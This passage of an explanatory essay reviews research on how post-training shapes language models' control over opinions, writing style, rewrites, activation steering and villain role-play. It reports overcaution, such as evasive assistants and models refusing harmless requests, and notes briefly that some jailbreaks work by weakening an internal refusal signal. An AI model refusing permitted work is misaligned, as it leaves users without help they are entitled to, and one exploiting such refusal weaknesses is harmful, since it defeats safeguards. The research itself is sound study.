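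But the study doesn't test this. Its training data concerned disagreements between reasonable people, and the researchers say the setup is "not meant to characterize deployed LLMs". Except in the runs with flipped labels, the one-sided training included no examples favouring the opposing side. Developers normally also train on many harmless requests, and can include ones that call for menace or cruelty in fiction. Anthropic's evasive assistants of 2022 improved when the company's researchers added more helpfulness prompts, which fits the idea that the balance of the data matters more than the presence of harmlessness data.

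Harmlessness training may also cause a different kind of failure, in which the model is still able to write the loan shark's speech but refuses to. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model's internal activity represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Pushing the activity in the "refusal" direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm, and some jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal alone. These results look more like a model declining a request than being unable to fulfill it.

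A refusal doesn't prove that the model still has the ability, though. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, tested two small assistants on political statements and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often refused to answer as a conservative, while Gemma-2-9B-IT rarely refused. For an average statement, Gemma activated 7.3 times as many distinct internal features (patterns of activity identified by a separate program) as Llama. When Kabir switched off 71 of Gemma's political features, it began refusing much more often. Kabir concludes that a model can refuse a harmless request because it lacks the ability to answer and falls back on its safety training. Switching off features could have damaged Gemma in other ways, and two models are too few to show how common this is. Still, a user who gets a refusal can't assume that a jailbreak would produce a good answer.

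Released assistants show nothing like the near-total loss in the experiment, at least on political views. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., May 2026) gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, a 70-item political questionnaire under 12 different personas. The choice of persona explained 88% of the variation in answers on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while differences between the models explained less than 3%. Under a hardline authoritarian persona, the average score on a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100) fell from about 56 to 6. In a separate check that explicitly allowed refusals, the models still refused only about 1% of the time.

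The personas had a large effect partly because Bućan and colleagues chose them to cover the political spectrum. The models also only had to pick one of five labels, and a model that picks "strongly agree" as an authoritarian might still write a weak speech as one. Control was also uneven. Five of the seven models gave economic answers that were less left-wing under the most radical left-wing persona than under a milder version, and models drifted toward familiar combinations of views even when a prompt asked for an unusual one, such as left-wing economics with traditional social values. Still, these are finished products from companies that train for harmlessness, and they readily adopted views far from their defaults.

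Developers can also make the safety limits adjustable. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) describes training a model on many sets of safety requirements so that it follows whichever set appears in its prompt. The intended users are organizations with differing needs, and the researchers recommend that only authorized people be able to change the requirements, after a review. A publisher of crime fiction could then permit threats between characters without retraining the model, but a novelist using an ordinary chatbot would be bound by the limits set by the company that runs it.

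## The writing style of tuned and base models

Writing in somebody's voice is harder than picking the label that fits their politics, because the voice affects the grammar and word choice of every sentence. When the loan shark sounds like a customer-service agent, the model has failed to write in the character's voice.

### The same passage continued by a person and by a model

The most careful comparison of style comes from Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They collected 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. This kept topic and genre roughly the same in the human and model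 texts.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. In each passage the researchers counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to tell kinds of writing apart. These are some of GPT-4o's results:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "He leaned on the counter, smiling." | 5.3 |
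| "That" clause as subject | "That the rent was late surprised nobody." | 2.6 |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "calm and careful" | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken." | about 0.5 |

All four tuned models heavily used the first four features, which pack a lot of information into a sentence. The Llama base models used them at rates much closer to those of humans. Size made little difference, as the 70-billion-parameter tuned Llama wrote in much the same style as the 8-billion one.

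Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Both words appeared in its news reports and academic prose as well as its fiction.

The base models still didn't write like people. Using only the feature counts, a simple statistical classifier could tell their passages from human ones about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right more than 90% of the time for the tuned models. A classifier that could also use combinations of features did better on the base models. The base models also sometimes got stuck, and one Llama passage repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times.

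Reinhart and colleagues kept only the 8,290 texts for which every model gave a usable answer, and some of the discarded answers were refusals. Their figures therefore show how tuned models write when they answer, and probably under-represent the most sensitive material.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used the same continuation method on more models and also found a shift towards dense, informational prose, though the size of the shift varied a lot between models. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) looked at conversation and found more strings of three or more nouns, and more verbs that normally need a living subject used with a lifeless one, as when a problem "bites".

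### Predictable models

A model's writing can be varied even if it doesn't resemble a person's. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested variety directly, using tasks that reward unpredictability. It compared the Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's tuned version and with models from three stages of the Tulu 3 recipe, which were built on the same base model.

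When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models gave 7 far too often, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing tendency. A list of ten random numbers most often contains three repeats. The base model's lists did too, but every tuned version most often produced a list with no repeats.

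The models also played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and chose the best reply. The scores below, for the 70-billion-parameter models, are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
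| Tulu, with preference training added | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The title's claim about creativity rests on a much smaller test. Three of the 70-billion-parameter models (the base model, Meta's version and the full Tulu) wrote 60 four-line poems in all on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, and crowdworkers compared them in pairs. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, but never the one rated most pleasant. It wrote the poem people preferred overall on only one topic, and its typical poem ranked lowest on preference.

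Across the sixty short poems, preference rose with pleasantness (a correlation of 0.34) and had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). This sample is too small to conclude much about creativity, but developers train on preferences like these. If the pattern holds more widely, the training would reward pleasant poems over original ones.

### How a liking for familiar text could make models repeat themselves

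Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, turned this suspicion into an argument with a formula. It goes as follows:

1. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. A rater who sees two equally good answers will therefore lean towards the more conventional one.
2. A base model's probability for an answer is a fair measure of how conventional it is. The reward that a model learns from raters is then, apart from noise, r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x). Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π₀ is the base model, and α is the strength of the liking for familiar text.
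3. Reinforcement learning maximizes this reward minus β times the penalty for drifting from π₀. The best solution is proportional to π₀(y|x)^γ e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.
4. If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. What remains is the base model's own probabilities raised to the power γ. Whenever α is above zero, γ is above one, and the commonest answers become commoner still.

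Suppose a base model can produce two equally good jokes about coffee and produces the first 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. Training raises these odds to the power γ. If γ is 5, the odds become about 7.6 to 1, and the trained model produces the first joke 88% of the time. If γ is 10, that rises to 98%. In the experiments on value disagreements, a small difference in reward produced the same kind of collapse, but here the difference arises even though neither joke is better.

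To check step 1, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Raters still gave higher helpfulness scores to the answers to which a base model assigned higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. This supports the argument, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the measured liking for the familiar may be good judgment.

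The researchers' remedy is a prompt. Instead of asking for a joke, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, they reason, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set. On poems, stories and jokes, this raised a measure of variety in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under a direct request. People who rated the similarity of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), saw a difference as well:

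| What the prompt asked for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Five at once | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

In verbalized sampling, the stated probabilities may matter less than the request for a list. For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, on simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the right answers with an ordinary prompt for up to 100 answers and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

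Either way, the tuned model could still produce varied text. A novelist who keeps pressing "regenerate" may get the same speech with small changes, like the repeated answers on the Spectrum Suite. Asking for five different speeches in a single prompt would work better.

### Default habits and stubborn ones

With style, as with opinions, a narrow default matters less than a habit that survives a clear instruction.

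ChatGPT's use of em dashes was long one such habit. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, it used to keep inserting them even when a user's instructions ruled them out. On November 14, 2025, in a post that Digital Trends reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now avoided em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions, which apply across conversations. Its default use of em dashes did not change, and Gizmodo reported that some users who replied to Altman were still getting them. Em dashes aren't dangerous, so a model can fail to follow a plain style instruction for reasons unrelated to safety.

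A program can count em dashes, so they are easier to remove with further training than a general way of writing. Reinhart and colleagues gave models 500 words of text and explicitly asked them to match its style, but the tuned models still drifted into dense prose. So that prose was more than a default for when no style is specified, although nobody had specifically told the models to avoid participial clauses. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked for only minimal edits to people's essays still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When people revised the essays, the share of any word class typically changed by less than 5%.

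The newest test of imitation uses models available in January 2026. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was consistent from one review to the next. They gave each of six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, a sample of a reviewer's writing and asked for a new review in the same style. They tried both a short prompt and one with detailed guidance on what to imitate.

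The imitations were scored with a program that places texts by the same author close together. Real reviews by the same person were on average 0.197 apart, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation succeeded if it came within about 0.265 of the author's own writing. Most models had difficulty doing this. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied whole sentences and phrases from the sample, far more than people reuse their own. For most models, the imitations formed a separate group, away from the reviewers they were meant to resemble.

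These were recent models from several companies, so the problem probably didn't end with GPT-4o. But Gupta and Ishihara didn't test base models, so their results can't show that post-training caused the failure. Copying an ordinary person's writing style from a small sample may simply be hard.

Further training seems to work better than prompting. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples could bring the variety of a model's output closer to the target, whether the model began with too little variety or too much. This suggests that the narrowness isn't permanent, though a novelist who only has a chat window can't do this training.

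### Which part of training produces the style

Reinhart and colleagues couldn't trace the style to a cause within tuning, because Meta and OpenAI don't document their methods fully enough. Open models allow a closer look. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off human stories partway through and had four stages of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. These are the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*:

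| Stage | Distance from human style | Variety of style across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model's stories were close to human style only on average. Individually, they varied in style six times as much as the human stories. Post-training made the stories more alike but moved their average style further from human writing. The final model also wrote in almost the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from a free self-publishing site.

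The most important result for the loan shark is about emotion. A classifier labelled about 20% of the human sentences as expressing conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Harmlessness training could well have caused this drop between the models, but so could raters who like pleasant prose, as the crowdworkers in the poetry contest did. Li and colleagues say that their design can't identify which training data or rewards were responsible. The change from the base model to the first tuned model is also hard to interpret, because the base model received only the story, while the tuned models also received an instruction.

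In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the smaller Olmo 3 through the same stages with different data. The figures are changes in variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
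| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's instruction examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. This probably explains why Think lost so much variety at the first stage, though the comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from Think's first stage. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. On story prompts, Think and Instruct both lost 63% of their variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

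Measurements at different training stages limit how much the familiarity argument can explain. Zhang and colleagues found that the variety of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. About seven-tenths of the loss therefore came before preference training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also found the largest drop at instruction tuning, in a separate open training pipeline. With verbalized sampling, the preference-trained Tulu model reached about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

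Instruction tuning may not create the sameness either. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had the Llama 3.1 base model complete a sentence offering a metaphor about time, and it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, without any further training, the model called time a river in 87% of its answers.

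The researchers also tried to teach the model a new metaphor by adding an example that called time a sandwich. With one copy in the training set, the tuned model still most often called time a river. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the set contained five to seven copies. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning brings out and strengthens preferences from pretraining. They tested metaphors on only five topics, and the result may not extend to grammatical preferences, such as one for participial clauses. Still, the experiment suggests that part of what people call the "AI voice" comes from what the base model learned in pretraining about how a helpful assistant talks.

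None of these studies isolates the effect of harmlessness training, because none compares the prose of the same model trained with and without the safety data. The grammatical habits seem unrelated to it, since using a participial clause doesn't make an answer more or less harmful. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* offers a more ordinary cause for some of them. Penalizing a small Qwen model for long answers made it favour some of the denser constructions.

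Harmlessness training is a more likely explanation for what tuned models leave out. Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, which would matter to a crime writer. The training might also affect innocent stories indirectly. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the lighthouse, again?*, generated 20,000 stories with four recent models, and nearly 90% contained stock elements such as a character called Elias or Elara, a lighthouse or a clockmaker. These elements are rare in the training data of the one open model. But most stories in that data involve copyrighted characters or adult content, so a model trained to avoid both would have only a small share of the stories left to draw on. Safety rules could plausibly make harmless fiction more alike in this way, but this remains a guess until someone changes the training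 data and measures how often the stock elements appear.

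## Changing one property of a text and leaving the rest alone

A novelist may want to make a loan shark's speech easier to read without making it less formal. This is less demanding than imitating a voice, and a program can measure how well a model does it. Chang and colleagues built the most direct test of this kind of control. The larger assistants they tested were better at judging how much to change the chosen property, but they still changed other properties as well.

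### Measuring a rewrite

The test places each text in the space introduced at the start, with one axis for each of four properties. A program measures each property by a fixed rule:

| Property | What the program measures | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Words per sentence and syllables per word, converted to a US school grade | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | The share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles against that of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
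| Variety of vocabulary | How many words pass, on average, before repetition reaches a set level | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

Zero and one mark the ends of the range that covers the middle 95% of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and television recaps. Anything below the range counts as 0, and anything above it counts as 1.

Requests drawn from chat logs would mostly test common combinations. Many people want a text made longer and more formal, but few want it shorter and more formal, so a model could score well while failing the second group. Chang and colleagues therefore spread their requests evenly over the space:

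1. They trained a simple classifier to tell the real texts from points scattered evenly over the space. If it gave a text a probability p of being real, they gave that text a weight of (1 − p)/p. A text from a crowded region, with p = 0.8, gets a weight of 0.25. A text from a sparse region, with p = 0.2, gets a weight of 4.
2. They used these weights to draw 64 texts and set 32 targets for each, which made 2,048 requests. Every target moved three randomly chosen properties up or down by between 0.1 and 0.7 and kept the fourth where it was.
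3. They put each target into words, such as "make it longer". They added "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, and scored the results in the same bands, so that a model didn't have to guess an exact number.

Suppose a user asks for an increase of 0.4 in reading difficulty and no change in formality. The rewrite raises reading difficulty by 0.6 and formality by 0.3. It has overshot by 0.2 in the requested direction and drifted by 0.3 in the other, which gives three scores:

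- total error = √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36
- miscalibration = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5
- side effect = 0.3 / √(0.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.45

The user wanted the text to be about four school grades harder, but it became six grades harder. Its formality rose as much as it would if nearly nine in every hundred words changed from types such as pronouns and verbs to types such as nouns and adjectives.

If the model had returned the text unchanged, the total error would have been 0.4, so this rewrite is barely closer to the target than the original was. The unchanged text would score 1 for miscalibration, because it makes none of the requested change, and would count as having no side effect. A low side-effect score is therefore a good result only if the model also changed the text.

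### What the models did

Chang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their study appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026, but the newest models it tested date from spring 2025.

Picking levels at random would give a median total error of 0.770. GPT-4.1 had the lowest error on a single attempt, at 0.429, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.452. Larger models judged the amount of change better. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B.

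Side effects hardly improved with model size. The best median was 0.718, from Llama-3.3-70B. A score of 0.71 means that a text moved as far sideways as it did along the requested line, so even this model's typical rewrite moved slightly further sideways than along the line. Some of that sideways movement comes from changing the three requested properties in the wrong proportions, which the definition also counts as a side effect.

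Two of the properties, difficulty and formality, give cleaner evidence of unrequested change. When the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text and didn't mention formality, it tended to make the text more formal as well. Its median error was also higher when a request moved the two properties in opposite directions (0.535) than when it moved them in the same direction (0.404). A request for a loan shark who speaks formally in short, simple sentences, for example, moves them in opposite directions.

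Refusals explain almost none of these errors. The researchers discarded refusals, endless loops and unrelated answers, which together made up 6 or fewer of the 2,048 responses for most models, though 22 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 24 for o3-mini. The study compares only finished assistants, not base or helpful-only models, so it can't show how much harmlessness training contributed to the errors. But training against harmful output seems unlikely to tie long words to formality.

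### Three ways to reduce the error

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Chang and colleagues tried several with Llama-3.1-8B, including one that asked the model to plan its edits first and one that warned it not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward. Specific advice on how to make the change, without the warning, lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Adding the warning to a plain request reduced side effects somewhat, but side effects stayed high with every prompt.

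Asking a model for several versions and keeping the one closest to the target works better than asking once. When the same small model wrote four versions, its median error fell to 0.404 and its side effects to 0.673, both better than any model's single attempt. The model can therefore produce better rewrites than it usually does. Further versions helped less, as each doubling of their number lowered the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 versions can't have brought it below about 0.25. The method also needs a program that can recognize the best version. One exists for reading difficulty, but for a quality such as menace in a novel, the writer would have to read every version.

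The third remedy was reinforcement learning, which gave the model a higher reward the closer its rewrite came to the target. To keep the problem simple, the researchers used only reading difficulty and formality, and asked for a change in one at a time. The figures are averages over 1,024 requests about new texts, and aren't comparable with the medians above, which come from harder requests.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
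|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 versions | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Before training, the model's average miscalibration was about the same as if it had left every text unchanged, and in 135 cases it did return the text word for word. Training the model to reduce total error ended the copying and cut miscalibration by 70%. Side effects rose slightly, probably because the copied texts had kept the earlier average low.

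Chang and colleagues also report that training separated the two properties. On requests to change both, the gap in side effects between unusual and usual combinations shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, but mostly because usual combinations got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322. Unusual combinations improved only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

Changing one property of a text can also change another. When asked to make a news story about a television judge much more informal, the trained model wrote that she was "totally getting roasted" on Twitter. Formality fell by 17 points, as requested, but the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. Chatty filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which added 3.9 grades, while shorter words removed only 1.2. Few readers would call the new version harder to read. The formulas only roughly measure what people mean by these properties. When the researchers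 had a language model judge which of two texts ranked higher on each property, it agreed with the formulas between 67% and 84% of the time.

Still, total error fell by 60% even though the model kept its harmlessness training. Much of the imprecision seems to come from a lack of practice, since developers seldom reward a model for changing a text by the right amount. *IFHierBench* (2026), a test of nested instructions, suggests a similar reason for models' trouble with exact character counts. Four of the seven models tested met such requirements only 24% to 32% of the time, perhaps because IFEval checks word counts but not character counts.

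### Reasoning training as a rival cause

Developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with one right answer. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* whether this training makes models worse at following instructions. They took 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions, and attached one to three requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on 50.71% of the problems.

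That low score doesn't identify a cause, so the researchers also trained four small Qwen2.5 models themselves. They drew on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Some models imitated long solutions by a stronger reasoning model, some learned by reinforcement from correct answers, and some did both. The 7-billion-parameter general model changed most:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Met every requirement | Average mathematics score |
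|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 15.95% | 13.59 |
| Imitation | 7.86% | 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 7.62% | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement only | 10.48% | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement only, with a bonus for marking off the reasoning | 14.52% | 24.80 |

Imitation training halved how often this model followed instructions and greatly improved its mathematics. The training set held only mathematics, so harmlessness training can't explain the drop. The evidence from the other three models is weaker. They started at 10% or below, and they lost between 2 and 9 problems out of 420 in every run but one, in which the model gained 4.

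Long reasoning seems to be part of the problem. Fu and colleagues gave another small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further reinforcement learning with different limits on answer length. Before this training, the model met every requirement on 17.14% of problems and scored 36.13 in mathematics. Training with a limit of about 1,000 tokens raised the share to 19.05% but lowered the mathematics score to 28.73. Training with a limit of about 8,000 lowered the share to 14.29% and raised the mathematics score to 39.82.

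The researchers suspect that a long train of thought puts too much distance between the requirement and the answer. To test this, they repeated the requirement at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met every requirement on 59.29% of problems, up from 43.81%, though its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. A reminder shouldn't help a model that lacks the skill, so the model had probably been missing some requirements it was able to meet.

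### Whether newer models still lose control when they reason

Most of the evidence from 2026 instead suggests that reasoning helps models follow complex instructions. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds requirements at different turns and the last answer must meet them all. Reasoning raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5 27B passed from 22.3% to 37.6%. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested what models do when instructions of different rank conflict. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high effort, while the accuracy of two Claude models fell at low effort and recovered at higher settings. In *IFHierBench*, the only two models that kept much accuracy on the most deeply nested requirements, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were both running at high effort.

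The task matters, however. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran IFEval on models that let users switch reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, five Qwen3 models lost 0.55 to 3.52 points. Three of Tencent's four tested Hunyuan models gained 1.48 to 3.33 points, and the other stayed level.

These averages are small because larger gains and losses partly cancel out. For Qwen3, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Reasoning helped with requirements that need counting or planning across the whole answer, and it hurt where one stray word or comma means failure. Senthil Kumar defined these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those results is partly due to how the groups were chosen. But the split also held for all four Hunyuan models, which gained 11 to 20 points on the planning group and lost 5 to 10 on the exact-form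 group. Longer answers account for much of the loss on exact form. Qwen3 lost 8.5 points overall on that group, but only about 2 when its answers with and without reasoning were of similar length.

Switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training behind it, so these comparisons don't repeat Fu and colleagues' experiment. Reasoning training could make a model somewhat worse at following instructions, and reasoning about the instructions could then make up for the loss. For a user, though, it is no longer generally true that more reasoning means less control. The exception is control over the reasoning itself: *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of open models' reasoning traces followed instructions about their own language, format or length.

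Models still have trouble meeting several requirements at once. In Xu and colleagues' test, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every checkable requirement on only 48.4% of tasks, even though the test included only tasks that a strong model could solve within eight tries. Most models passed about a third as often with three requirements as with one. Conversation length made no detectable difference, and models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones. These results are evidence against distance from the requirement as a general explanation for the failures, at least across the turns of a conversation.

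### Steering from inside the model

People with access to a model's internals can also steer it without a prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In the simplest form of activation steering, a researcher records the activations on sentences that have some property and on sentences that lack it, then subtracts one average from the other:

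v = average activation with the property − average activation without it

While the model writes, the researcher adds v, usually multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activations. If the method works, the output shifts towards the property, and a larger multiple shifts it further. That would be an appealing way to make a text slightly more menacing. SafeSteer, a method for adding safety training to a finished model, uses the same technique to make its teacher model refuse.

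In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of activation steering with prompting and with a short course of training. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three sizes of Qwen3 and one of SmolLM3. The goal was to make the model write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, in response to open requests like "Tell a story". Another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and adherence to the request.

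In base models, steering could add the concept to the text, but it made the writing worse. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." Tuned models stayed fluent and kept to the request, but steering barely increased how much their texts mentioned the concept. When the researchers tried to remove toxic language instead, steering had at least a mild effect on tuned models too.

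Whether this is a loss of control depends on who is trying to control the model. The tuned models kept following the prompt when their activations were steered, as most users would want. Prompting a model to specialize in carrots worked well, but prompting was worse than steering at removing toxicity, so neither method is best for everything.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a different failure. They used activation steering to reduce social stereotypes. It suppressed stereotyped output in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed output unrelated to stereotypes, and an overall score could hide the difference. They hypothesise that fine-tuning confines a model's activations to fewer directions, so that steering one behaviour also changes others. Behaviours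 would then be linked inside the model much as reading difficulty and formality are linked in text, though nobody has shown that the two effects are connected.

Neither study isolates safety training, because both compare models before and after fine-tuning as a whole, and carrots give a model no reason for caution. Another comparison suggests that reasoning training also affects steering. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found a direction that controlled cognitive biases, such as neglect of base rates, in an instruction-tuned model. The same procedure did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained on reasoning examples. Tuned models therefore don't resist all activation steering, and how well it works may depend on the kind of post-training.

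## Asking models to play villains

Most requests in the tests of rewriting and activation steering gave a model no reason for caution, but a request to play a villain does. Although playing a villain harms nobody, a convincing one lies, threatens and manipulates, all of which harmlessness training discourages. If the training damages harmless work, villain roles are a likely place to find the damage.

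Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay to look for it. They took scenes from a large collection of fiction and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels. Paragons, such as Jean Valjean, are selfless. The second level is people who are flawed but good, and the third is egoists, who put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish anyone ill. Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt people. The test used 800 characters, 200 at each level, from 325 scenes.

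The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor playing a named character, then gives the character's profile and the scene. The researchers chose this framing to distinguish bad acting from a refusal to take part.

### Scoring a performance

Another language model acts as judge. It lists each moment at which the character behaves out of character and rates how serious the lapse is, from 1 to 5. The score is

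S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term makes up for the fact that a longer part offers more chances to slip.

Suppose a model plays the loan shark. The judge deducts 3 points because he offers the baker a payment plan out of sympathy, and 2 because he apologizes for calling so late. The deductions total 5 (D), the largest is 3 (Dₘ), and he speaks 4 times (T), so the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8. Without the apology, it would have been 3.8.

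| Level | Share of the full collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The average scores for paragons and villains differ by only 0.59, or roughly one more minor lapse per performance. Four extra turns of speech would raise a score by about as much. So the models played villains somewhat worse than paragons, but they didn't fail at it.

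Nearly three-quarters of the decline (0.43) comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. The decline from egoists to villains is only another 0.09. The loan shark wants his money and has no particular wish to see the baker suffer, so he would probably count as an egoist, which places him after the larger drop.

The pattern held whether the prompt said "you are" the character or "you are playing" the character. Reasoning didn't help either. Among seven models that can answer with or without reasoning, villains averaged 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it.

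Models may play villains badly because they have seen few of them, as villains make up only 2.6% of the collection. But egoists are more common in it than paragons, so if the collection is a fair guide to the fiction that models learn from, scarcity in fiction can't explain the largest drop. Selfish characters may still be rare in the examples that developers use in post-training, which mostly show a helpful assistant.

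### Scheming turned into shouting

Yi and colleagues also averaged the penalties by type of character trait. The average was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. In their longer 2025 preprint, the villain traits with the highest penalties were hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52), above manipulative (3.39) and cruel (3.33).

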